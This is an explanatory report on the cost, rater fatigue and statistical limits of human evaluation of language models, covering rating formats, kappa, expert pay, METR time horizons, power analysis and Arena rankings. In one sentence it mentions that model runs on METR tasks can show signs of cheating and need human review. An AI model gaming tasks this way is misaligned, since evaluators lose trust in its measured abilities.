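# Scalability limits of human evaluation of language models: cost, rater fatigue and the pace of model releases

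## How people are used to evaluate language models

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, which is a user's question or instruction. In human evaluation, people called raters judge what the model writes. One rater's verdict on a single output, or on a pair of outputs, is called a judgement. Developers use judgements to choose between versions of a model, and researchers use them to check whether cheaper automatic measures track anything people care about.

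Many tests of language models need no human raters. A question about the capital of France has one right answer, and a computer can run code against prepared tests and count the failures. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of methods, calls such tasks closed-ended and contrasts them with open-ended ones, such as drafting an essay or counselling a patient, where many different replies can be good. The older automatic measures for open-ended text count the words that a reply shares with a reference answer. They work badly when a difference of one or two words matters. For example, "keeps for four days" and "keeps for fourteen days" share nearly every word, but food kept for the longer time may make somebody ill. Language models can also judge replies, but researchers then need human judgements to find out how far to trust the models.

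In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) screened 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025 to see how researchers use human raters. By their counts, the share of papers on long-form text that included a human evaluation fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. The number of papers with such an evaluation almost doubled, from 446 to 872, but the total number of papers on long-form text grew faster. These counts are rough because language models sorted the papers, and about a fifth of those they selected failed a later check by hand.

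### One evaluation from start to finish

In a typical evaluation, reported in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked practising American physicians to judge how well four systems answered medical questions. Three were general-purpose models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and the fourth was OpenEvidence, a specialised tool that physicians consult while treating patients.

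The study used questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence during one week of June 2026. It left out follow-up questions, non-English questions and anything that might identify a patient, and drew 100 questions from each of 36 medical specialties. A language model lightly reworded them to remove remaining personal details. The researchers then collected answers from all four systems through their APIs.

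To recruit raters, OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 214 responded and 149 finished the survey. Each physician received up to 18 questions from their own specialty. Many projects also train their raters after recruiting them. Mei and colleagues spent three weeks training people to read papers against a list of 37 questions. The training included a group meeting, ten practice papers, one-to-one talks about the disagreements, and five more papers as a test.

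For each question, a physician saw two answers from randomly chosen systems, in random order and identical formatting, with the names hidden. The physician compared them on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, using a five-point scale from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better". The survey produced 1,156 comparisons on 620 of the questions. The main analysis left out 18 ratings submitted in under ten seconds.

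Raters who see the same pair often disagree. Feng and colleagues kept the disagreements and counted every rating as a separate comparison, while other researchers resolve them. About 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read by hand describe a procedure for resolving disagreements. Majority vote is the most common, followed by averaging and then by discussion until the raters reach a consensus. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends choosing an approach based on the subject, keeping split verdicts on matters of taste because they are informative, but sending a disagreement over a dangerous drug combination to further experts.

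The last step turns the verdicts into a score. A win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons that a model wins. On accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win rate of 45.0% against GPT-5.5, which sounds like a defeat until one sees that GPT-5.5 won only 14.7%; the remaining 40% or so were ties. For their headline figure, Feng and colleagues therefore subtracted losses from wins:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

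The researchers weighted the comparisons so that each opponent counted equally. OpenEvidence scored +24.7% on accuracy and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1%. To estimate how much these scores depended on chance, the researchers redrew the set of questions at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the scores each time. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval, which ran from 18.4% to 30.8% for OpenEvidence. Claude Opus 4.8 scored −1.5%, with an interval from −9.3% to 6.3%. Because that interval includes zero, the study does not establish whether the model wins more often than it loses.

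This result should be interpreted with some caution because OpenEvidence ran the survey, used questions from its own users, and had its own product come out ahead. The outside researchers agreed the plan with the company beforehand and analysed the data with the systems' names hidden. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among physicians without an OpenEvidence account, and smaller again on questions from an independent test, but it remained in both cases.

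### Four formats for a judgement

Suppose somebody asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and a model answers, "Up to two weeks. Cool it quickly, and reheat it until it steams." The advice on cooling and reheating is sound, but two weeks is too long, since food-safety agencies advise keeping cooked rice for only a few days.

On a rating scale, the rater gives the answer a number, such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness. If an answer is useful except for one dangerous figure, one rater may give it a 2 because of the figure and another a 3 because the rest is useful, and a reader can't tell from the scores alone why they differ. People also use scales differently, so two raters with the same opinion of an answer may give it a 3 and a 4.

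A pairwise comparison avoids that problem by showing raters a second answer beside the first: "Three days at most, then throw it out." Most raters would presumably choose the second. The choice is quick to make and easy to count, but it doesn't record that the second answer gives no advice on cooling. If both answers are bad, one still wins unless raters can reject both.

A rubric is a written list of criteria by which a rater scores the output. In *HealthBench*, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, each rubric item has a criterion and a number of points, positive or negative, and the rater marks the criterion as met or not met, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). For the rice question, a rubric might give 5 points for a limit of a few days, 2 points for advice to cool the rice quickly, and −6 for any limit long enough to be unsafe. The first answer then scores −4 and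 the rival 5. People have to write these criteria in advance. For *HealthBench*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026).

Raters can also mark errors in the text itself. Here the rater would highlight "Up to two weeks", label it a major error, and perhaps add an overall score. The format comes from machine translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional raters used it for nearly all language pairs in the field's yearly competition. The 2026 competition has moved to a variant that shows the rater several translations of the same passage side by side (WMT, 2026). Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, who designed that variant, also found that wording and layout affect how closely raters agree (*Contrastive ESA*, 2026). When they gave translators clearer guidelines,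 a tutorial and a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of five with a description for each band, the average gap between two translators' scores for the same passage fell from 15.9 points to 13.4.

None of these formats dominates research practice. In the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read in full, 26% used a yes-or-no judgement, 22% pairwise comparisons, 22% a scale of agreement or quality, and 21% some other numerical scale. Researchers disagree about rubrics. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends them because they break a vague impression into narrower questions that raters can answer more consistently. Feng and colleagues chose pairwise comparisons partly because a rubric fixes in advance what a good answer contains, and a physician may see a merit or a danger that the rubric's writers did not foresee. Both points seem right. A stricter form makes raters' judgements more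 alike, but it can do so by keeping raters from reporting what they notice.

### Who the raters are

Researchers recruit crowd workers, who usually have no specialist training, through online platforms for short tasks. Crowd workers suit studies of what ordinary users like, especially when preferences may differ between groups. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), researchers used Prolific to recruit 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, in 22 groups defined by location, age, ethnicity and political affiliation, to evaluate 28 models.

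Trained staff are a smaller group who learn one set of guidelines well. Evaluators use them when consistency matters more than professional knowledge, for example to apply a long rubric to thousands of outputs.

Expert raters have professional training in the field that the output belongs to. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used them to judge legal documents, engineering designs and other work products from 44 occupations. The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Other professionals from each occupation then ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by people, and explained their rankings. These graders also considered style, layout and relevance, which is a large part of why the researchers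 did not use software to grade the work.

Volunteers cost nothing and bring their own prompts. On Arena, a public website that formerly went by the name LMArena, a visitor types in anything at all, reads two anonymous answers and votes for one, calls a tie, or rejects both. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ* only votes from before that moment count. Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in its main text ranking on 22 November 2026. Nobody can compare every model with every other under equal conditions at that scale, so Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired contests. It gives each model a strength s, chosen so that the predicted results match the votes as closely as possible:

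probability that A beats B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A model of strength 3 should beat a model of strength 1 in three votes out of four, even if voters have never compared the two. Arena also publishes the best and worst rank each model could hold, given the uncertainty in all the scores.

Research papers are often vague about which of these people did the rating. Mei and colleagues found that 29% of the papers they reviewed gave no information about raters' backgrounds. Of the rest, half used people they described as domain experts, 31% used students, and 13% used the papers' own authors.

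### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same verdict on the same item. The raw share is easy to read and easy to overrate, because two people who say yes to most things will agree often without looking. Suppose two raters each decide whether 100 answers are acceptable:

| | Rater 2: acceptable | Rater 2: not acceptable | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater 1: acceptable | 70 | 10 | 80 |
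| Rater 1: not acceptable | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 answers, or 80%. But each accepts 80% of everything. If they had handed out those verdicts at random, they would both have said yes 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both no 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, which makes 68% agreement by luck alone. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

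kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. If each rater had accepted only half of the answers and they had still agreed on 80%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.60.

Real figures are close to those in the example. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians applying the test's criteria disagreed on 22.5% of cases and marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. If each case had two physicians with that same pass rate, kappa would be about 0.36. In *GDPval*, professionals agreed on 71% of comparisons. Agreement was higher in *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding models, where a second software engineer matched the first on 85% of rubric criteria. However, both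 engineers had seen the verdict of several automated judges wherever those judges were unanimous, which probably raised the figure.

Feng and colleagues report agreement of 74% to 77%, but they counted two physicians as agreeing if their answers were within one step of each other on the five-step scale. Two people answering at random would agree by this measure 52% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for ease of checking. The researchers call most of this agreement "moderate to high", which is generous given the low kappas.

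Agreement also depends on what people have to judge. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) estimated how well a single rater matches the pooled verdict of all raters. Kappa was 0.74 on a set of judgements about factual consistency and 0.27 on one about the safety of conversations. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts scored analyses of financial reports, and their agreement after correction for chance was close to zero. Many readers never learn of such problems, because only 51% of the papers with more than one rater in the review by Mei and colleagues report agreement.

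### What sets the scale

As the medical comparison shows, noisy judgements can still produce a reliable average if there are enough of them. The number needed for a human evaluation is therefore the first thing to work out, and it multiplies with the number of tasks, outputs per task and raters per output. *GDPval* had 220 tasks with three outputs each and three raters per output, which came to 1,980 comparisons for every model. The median paper in the review by Mei and colleagues used only three raters and 170 items.

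The hours that qualified raters can give also limit human evaluation. Feng and colleagues had contact details for most licensed physicians in the United States, but only about one in 80 invitations led to a completed survey.

The remaining quantity is the time until the model changes, because a score applies to one version of a model, with fixed weights and settings. OpenEvidence had no version number, so the researchers could report only the date they used it, 15 June 2026. By 22 November, Arena's ranking included Claude Opus 5.5 and three Gemini 4 models, which succeeded two of the other systems the physicians had compared.

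## What a human judgement costs in time and money

Raters' time makes up most of the cost of a human evaluation, so a planner can estimate the budget by multiplying a few numbers:

cost = items × raters per item × hours per judgement × hourly pay × (1 + overhead)

An item is one output, or one pair of outputs, that needs a judgement. Overhead is the project's spending on everything except the main round of judgements, as a share of its spending on that round. It covers recruiting and training raters, testing whether they are qualified, checking their work, and paying for work the project later rejects.

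Suppose a developer wants 1,000 pairwise comparisons of short answers, with three raters for each pair. At five minutes per judgement the raters work for 250 hours, and at $50 an hour they cost $12,500 before overhead. Now suppose the outputs are long professional documents. Each comparison takes an hour, and the developer pays $100 an hour because only specialists can make it. The raters then work for 3,000 hours and cost $300,000. Both designs produce 3,000 judgements, but the second costs 24 times as much. (The 1,000 pairs are a round number; a real study would choose its size by the smallest difference it needs to detect.)

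The developer has to pay again when the model changes, because a new version writes new outputs that nobody has judged:

total cost = cost per version × number of versions

Evaluating four versions a year with the second design would cost $1.2 million. This slightly overstates the cost, since evaluators can reuse a rubric or a training course for several rounds.

### An itemised bill

Few studies publish their costs in enough detail to fill in the formula. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It examines how five language models reply to people who seek emotional support, and whether the replies help users to think for themselves or do the thinking for them. Three clinical experts wrote the coding manual. Seven graduate students in clinical fields applied it, scoring each reply on ten attributes, answering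 five yes-or-no questions about it, and highlighting the passages that supported their scores.

| Stage | Hours | Cost | Cost per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert calibration and writing the manual | 40 | $2,500 | $62.50 |
| Training reviewers and reliability workshops | 15 | $1,500 | $100 |
| Main round of judgements | 163 | $6,528 | $40 |
| Total | 218 | $10,528 | $48 |

The main round produced 4,924 judgements, at about two minutes and $1.33 each. The first two rows add $4,000 in overhead, or 61% of the cost of the main round. The same percentage would raise the $12,500 in the first example above to about $20,000. The percentage would probably be lower for a larger project, because a manual costs the same to write however many judgements follow. The researchers also excluded the ratings of one of the seven reviewers after quality checks.

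The calibration rounds added 400 judgements, bringing the total to 5,324 at just under $2 each. That is cheap for clinical work, and much of the saving came from the study's design. The reviewers were students rather than practising clinicians, and two minutes is quick for a form with 15 entries. The main round's 4,924 judgements covered 4,100 replies, so most replies had only one reviewer. Using three reviewers for every reply would have raised the cost of that round to about $16,300.

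The models wrote 42,230 replies, and the reviewers saw about a tenth of them. At the same price, judging every reply once would have cost about $56,000, and judging each one three times would have cost about $168,000. Badawi and colleagues conclude that reliable clinical judgement was the main bottleneck and running the models a smaller problem.

### An hour for each comparison

*GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, has 1,320 tasks, at least 30 for each of its 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work. Professionals need seven hours on average to complete a task, and several weeks for the longest. Other people reviewed each task five times on average, about 6,600 reviews in total, which made the set expensive to build even before anyone graded a model.

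Patwardhan and colleagues used expert graders on a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, which OpenAI has released to the public. A grader read the request and up to 17 reference files before ranking the unlabelled pieces of work. The blinding was imperfect because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, and a grader who knew the models might have recognised Claude by its frequent use of the first person.

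Each comparison took more than an hour on average, about thirty times as long as a judgement in the counselling study. At an hour each, the 1,980 comparisons for one model would take one person about a year of full-time work. If graders earned $100 an hour, one model would cost $198,000, and the paper's seven models about $1.4 million. Grading all 1,320 tasks this way would cost six times as much. These estimates are rough because the $100 rate is an assumption and a grader who ranks several pieces of work together needs to read the request only once.

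*GDPval* keeps down the cost of evaluating each new model. Graders compare every model's work with the same professional's work, so an eighth model would need another 1,980 comparisons, instead of the 13,860 needed to compare it with each of the seven earlier models.

The saving lasts only while the professional's work remains a useful baseline. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, which left plenty of room to measure improvement. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that output from stronger models could eventually replace the human work as the baseline, so that the test never reaches a ceiling. That would work, but the new win rates wouldn't be comparable with the old ones unless graders also judged some earlier models against the new baseline.

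Patwardhan and colleagues list cost among the limitations of *GDPval*, and they trained an automated grader to reduce it. The grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Even this small gap could affect a ranking if the grader's mistakes favour particular models, and agreement rates don't show whether they do. The researchers still recommend human experts, and they do not offer automated grades for every task in the subset.

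### What experts are paid

Pay varies at least as much as the difficulty of the work. The graduate students in the counselling study cost $40 an hour. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, pays programmers at least $50 an hour to attempt its tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR assumed expert machine-learning work costs $150 an hour in a separate study of when AI agents become more expensive than people. The $150 is not a wage anybody received, but it suggests what METR thinks such work is worth.

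Official wage statistics are a poor guide to what experienced raters charge. *GDPval* used median wages to value its tasks in dollars, which is reasonable for estimating the work's economic value. But its professionals were experienced and had a record of promotion, so most could presumably earn more than the median elsewhere. An evaluator who budgets for the median wage will probably get less experienced raters, or fewer of them.

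### Why stronger models cost more to judge

As models improve, evaluators give them longer and harder tasks, because tasks that every model completes don't show which model is better. The outputs take longer to read and check, and fewer people have the knowledge to check them, so both the time per judgement and the hourly pay tend to rise.

In *GDPval*, judging took about one hour for work that took seven hours to do. If the same ratio held for tasks that take a professional 40 hours, each comparison would take nearly six hours. The 1,980 comparisons for one model would take about 11,300 hours and cost $1.1 million at $100 an hour. The ratio could be different for other kinds of work. Some long tasks are easy to check, such as making a program run faster without changing its results. A research plan may take much longer to judge, because its flaws appear only when somebody tries to carry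 it out.

The best evidence on what long tasks demand of people comes from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. To find out how long each task takes a person, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these people generally get the same instructions and tools as the models and work as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, so one very slow attempt affects it less than it would affect an ordinary average.)

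Software scores the results of these tasks automatically, so METR pays people to set the scale, not to judge outputs. But the work requires the same scarce specialists, and their hours add up quickly. In the original study, more than 800 human attempts took 2,529 hours in total. In the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so nearly half produced no completion time.

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, METR's David Rein estimated that human attempts at the main set of tasks had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly a few hundred thousand. At $50 an hour, the 2,529 hours of attempts would cost about $126,000, which is consistent with his estimate. Rein added that longer tasks require more specialised people, who charge more and fail more often. The extra hours, higher rates and more frequent failures multiply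 together to raise the cost of a successful attempt.

Models have quickly outgrown the tasks. By Lee's account, GPT-4 could handle tasks of about four minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 could handle ones of about 12 hours in February 2026. Lee calculates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. If half of the attempts failed, as in the original study, the cost per successful attempt would be $16,000. METR would also have to find experienced programmers with a month to spare, and Lee expects many would have to leave their jobs to take part.

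METR has added longer tasks, but too few to keep up with the best models. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do almost all of its tasks. METR now warns that the suite's results are unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours.

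### When estimates replace measurements

If human attempts become too expensive, evaluators can estimate how long a task would take a person. METR does this for some tasks, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the longer tasks are more likely to have estimated times. Cotra, who works at METR, gives this as one reason not to take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. Another is that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 66 hours.

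The way people are paid can also bias estimates of how long a task takes. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the writer of one HCAST task reports that no professional completed it in a timed attempt. METR based its estimate mainly on the hours reported by a playtester the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor says both were honest, but finds the incentive troubling. This is one person's account of one task, but the problem could arise wherever an evaluator pays by the hour and can't observe the work.

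ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to test how much such errors matter. METR's usual method ignores failed human attempts, and taking them into account raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. However, none of the variations changed the estimated doubling time by as much as 10%. Cheap estimates may therefore be good enough to measure how fast models are improving, while leaving considerable doubt about what a model can do today. METR may also have assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, and the bias this could cause remains untested.

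METR's latest results, presented on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), make the shortage of human data more pressing. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal also reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If evaluators relied on human judgement alone to follow this trend, and checking continued to take a fixed share of working time, the hours per judgement would also double every 3.6 months and be about eight times as high after 11 months.

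The update also includes some tasks that software cannot score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations that METR might use in its research, and METR's staff judged the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

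METR would find it hard to hand this judging to outside contractors, since its own researchers know best what METR would use. Every hour they spend judging is also an hour away from their other research. That may help explain why, as Faisal reports, the update has too few tasks of this kind to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

### Whether money or people run out first

One objection is that these sums are trivial for the companies that build the models. For a hypothetical $100 million training run, the $300,000 evaluation would add 0.3% to the cost, and the estimated $1.1 million for week-long tasks would add about 1%.

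For a large developer evaluating one finished model, the objection is mostly right. OpenAI could afford expert graders for seven models in *GDPval*, although its researchers still called the process expensive. The objection is weaker if the developer wants to compare many candidate versions during training. Evaluating twenty candidates under the $300,000 design would cost $6 million and take 60,000 hours of work by qualified people. A developer can't increase the supply of experienced tax lawyers or cardiologists the way it can buy more computing power for a larger training run.

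Training budgets also have little bearing on what universities can afford. The median study in the review by Mei and colleagues, with three raters and 170 items, would need 510 judgements if every rater judged every item. If each judgement took five minutes at $50 an hour, the total would be $2,125 before overhead. If each took an hour at $100 an hour, it would be $51,000. Many research groups could pay the first sum several times a year, but the second would probably be a major expense even once. Money is therefore often the first limit for universities, and it pushes them towards short outputs, student raters and small samples. The counselling study, though unusually large for its field, made all of these compromises to some degree.

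More money would not remove the shortage of experts. In the medical comparison by Feng and colleagues, each physician who finished the survey supplied about eight comparisons. At that rate, 3,000 comparisons would require almost 390 physicians. If one invitation in 80 led to a completed survey, as in that study, recruiting them would take about 31,000 invitations. Evaluating the next version of the model would require sending as many again, perhaps to many of the same people.

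Longer contracts would help, because a project needs fewer people when each one gives more time. To supply 3,000 hours, it needs 750 experts for four hours each or 75 for a full 40-hour week. It is hard to recruit and train 750 people, but those who work a full week may have to take leave from their jobs. Higher pay makes either option easier, but it may also draw raters away from evaluators who can't match it. A university that offers $40 an hour is unlikely to keep a machine-learning expert who can earn $150 elsewhere.

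Independent testers face both limits. METR says its capacity is limited and it may skip some models. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no time horizon. In the AXRP interview, Rein estimated that a model's attempt at one of the longer tasks costs at most a tenth of what a qualified person would charge, but he described creating the tasks as the most expensive and difficult part of the work. Several human reviewers also have to examine any of the roughly 1,000 runs per model that show signs of cheating. A grant could pay for more task creation and review, but METR would first have to find and train people who can do it.

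## How many judgements it takes to rank models

The number of judgements an evaluation needs depends mainly on how close the models are. Suppose raters compare model A with model B on n different prompts, and A's true win rate is 50% plus a small edge δ. Chance typically shifts the observed win rate by about 0.5/√n, its standard error.

Researchers usually call a result significant if equally good models would produce one as extreme less than 5% of the time. For that, the observed win rate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors away from 50%. If A's edge were exactly that large, the study would still miss it about half of the time, because chance lowers the observed win rate as often as it raises it. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference that exists, and most planners aim for 80%. That requires an edge 0.84 standard errors larger:

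δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5 / √n

Solving for n gives the number of comparisons:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ²

| True win rate | Comparisons | Rater hours at two minutes each | Rater hours at one hour each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 196 | 7 | 196 |
| 55% | 784 | 26 | 784 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 163 | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 653 | 19,600 |

Halving one model's edge over another quadruples the number of judgements needed to detect it. For short answers, one person could make enough judgements to detect a two-point edge in about a month. At an hour per comparison, as in *GDPval*, the same number of judgements would take one person about two and a half years.

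Ties raise these numbers because the formula counts only comparisons with a winner. If 40% of comparisons end in ties, as in the medical study by Feng and colleagues, a planner needs about 1,300 comparisons to get 784 with a winner. Raters' mistakes also raise the numbers by pulling the observed win rate towards 50%.

### Why more raters can't replace more prompts

The formula also assumes that every comparison is independent, which is false when several raters judge the same prompt. If model A happens to be good at the task, most of them will prefer it, so the second and third verdicts add less information than the first. Verdicts from the same rater are also related, since somebody who likes long answers will tend to favour the wordier model throughout. A better formula separates these sources of variation:

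standard error = √(V_prompt / n + V_rater / R + V_rest / J)

Here n is the number of prompts, R is the number of raters, who share the work equally, and J is the total number of judgements. V_prompt measures how much A's chance of winning varies between prompts, and V_rater measures how much raters differ in their general liking for A. V_rest covers the remaining variation, including a rater's own inconsistency.

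For an evenly matched pair, the three variances add up to 0.25. Suppose they are 0.10, 0.01 and 0.14. Two raters would then agree on 70% of prompts, close to the 71% in *GDPval*. The 0.01 for raters is a guess, and it means that a typical rater's win rate for A is about ten percentage points from the average.

| Prompts | Raters per prompt | Raters in total | Judgements | Standard error of the win rate |
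| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3 | 100 | 3,000 | 1.6 points |
| 3,000 | 1 | 100 | 3,000 | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 3,000 | 5.9 points |

Tripling the raters per prompt lowers the standard error from 1.8 points to 1.6, while spending the same money on new prompts lowers it to 1.3. In the last row, the same three people judge everything, so their personal tastes barely average out. A researcher interested only in those three people's preferences could drop the rater term, which would cut the standard error to 1.2 points, but readers usually want to know what people in general prefer.

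Measuring inter-rater agreement requires repeated judgements. They may also be the cheaper option when each new prompt is expensive, as in *GDPval*, where a professional has to complete every task first.

### Most published studies are too small

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons on rating scales from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. In 69% of the experiments, raters saw 100 items or fewer. To find out what such studies could detect, the researchers estimated how much items and raters vary in several large datasets with many ratings per item, then used those estimates to simulate thousands of experiments.

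The most common design used three raters and 100 items. With the variation typical of most of the datasets studied, it had enough statistical power to detect only differences of at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even in the least noisy case, detecting a difference of 0.2 points took at least ten ratings for each of the 100 items.

Card and colleagues therefore recommend more raters per item in particular. In their simulations, more raters per item also means a larger panel, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to buy new prompts. With only three people on the panel, individual taste can be the biggest source of error, as in the last row of the table.

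Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. In one of the paper's examples, 65% of people prefer system B. A survey of 100 people would detect this more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 would do so only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, B's lead is significant only if at least 18 (72%) choose it, so every significant result in B's favour overstates its true lead. If researchers publish mainly significant results, the literature will overstate how much models improve.

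*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites a median of 100 texts per human evaluation. It adds that good models may differ less often or in subtler ways, so evaluators need more judgements to tell them apart. By the simple formula, the smallest edge a study can reliably detect falls from 14 points with 100 independent comparisons to about 11 with 170, the median in the 2026 review by Mei and colleagues. If the same three raters judge all 170 items, the smallest detectable edge is about 18 points under the variances assumed above.

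None of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read used a power analysis to choose its sample size. The sizes ranged from 10 to 23,040, but 15% of the papers gave no size, and only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), which studies how to detect whether a model has already seen test questions, also describes sample-size planning as rare in language research. It reports that the textbook formula was inaccurate for that problem at the sample sizes the formula gave. A planner should therefore treat 784 as a first estimate and check it by simulation. This involves assuming an edge and the three variances, generating thousands of artificial datasets, running the planned test on each, and counting how often it detects the edge.

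### Ranking models without comparing every pair

Arena's 427 models form 90,951 pairs. Testing every pair for a five-point edge, at 784 comparisons each, would take about 71 million votes, and Arena has 9.2 million. Arena avoids the need to test every pair by estimating a Bradley–Terry strength for each model.

Suppose A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with B, and B wins 60 of 90 with C. The odds are 3 to 1 that A beats B and 2 to 1 that B beats C. If C has strength 1, then B has strength 2 and A has strength 6, so A should beat C in 6/7 of comparisons, or about 86%.

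Suppose raters do compare A with C, and A wins only 70 of 100 comparisons. No three strengths reproduce all the results exactly, so the method uses the strengths that make the whole set of votes most probable. These are about 3.2 for A, 1.5 for B and 1 for C. The predicted win rate of A over C is now 76%, between the direct result and the indirect estimate. The new votes also lower the estimate for A against B from 75% to 69%.

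Indirect comparisons are less precise than direct ones. When the models are close, estimating the gap between A and C only through B takes about four times as many votes as comparing them directly. Indirect comparisons are still useful because each vote on B helps to place every model that raters have compared with B.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model, but which of two models is better can depend on the prompt. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two small OpenAI models many times on 80 prompts. Each won about half of the time overall, but one had a better than 75% chance of winning on 23 prompts, and the other did on about 20. If raters compare model A with B mostly on coding and B with C mostly on essays, the indirect estimate for A against C may therefore be wrong however many votes they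 cast.

Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) compared several ranking methods and found that Bradley–Terry was accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons. When the numbers were uneven, a new model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a rating system from competitive gaming, gave the most consistent results. Uneven numbers need not bias a Bradley–Terry fit if its assumptions hold, but a new model with fewer comparisons has a noisier score, so it is more likely to rank first by luck.

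### Volunteer voting on Arena

Arena converts strengths into scores on the scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520. A seven-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51%, and detecting it with 80% power would take almost 20,000 direct votes. The fifteenth model had 1,493 points, so the leader should win only about 55% of decisive votes against it.

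An Arena ranking from 5 December 2025 had 4,722,035 votes on 280 models, so volunteers have since added about 12,800 votes a day. At that rate, a model that appeared in one of every twenty comparisons would collect about 640 votes a day.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before a new model gets a public rank. This takes days or weeks. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that GPT-6 Astra joined the web-development ranking on 5 September and the text ranking on 11 September. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash joined the same two rankings on 10 and 25 September. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had a text rank by 22 November.

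A model's first rank can be imprecise. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the 95% confidence interval is roughly ±21 points, while only 34 points separated the top fifteen models in November. In the December 2025 ranking, the interval was ±8 points for a model with 7,980 votes and ±4 for one with 74,939. Categories with fewer votes have wider intervals. In a November 2025 Arena ranking for expert prompts, the top model had 562 votes and an interval of ±26.

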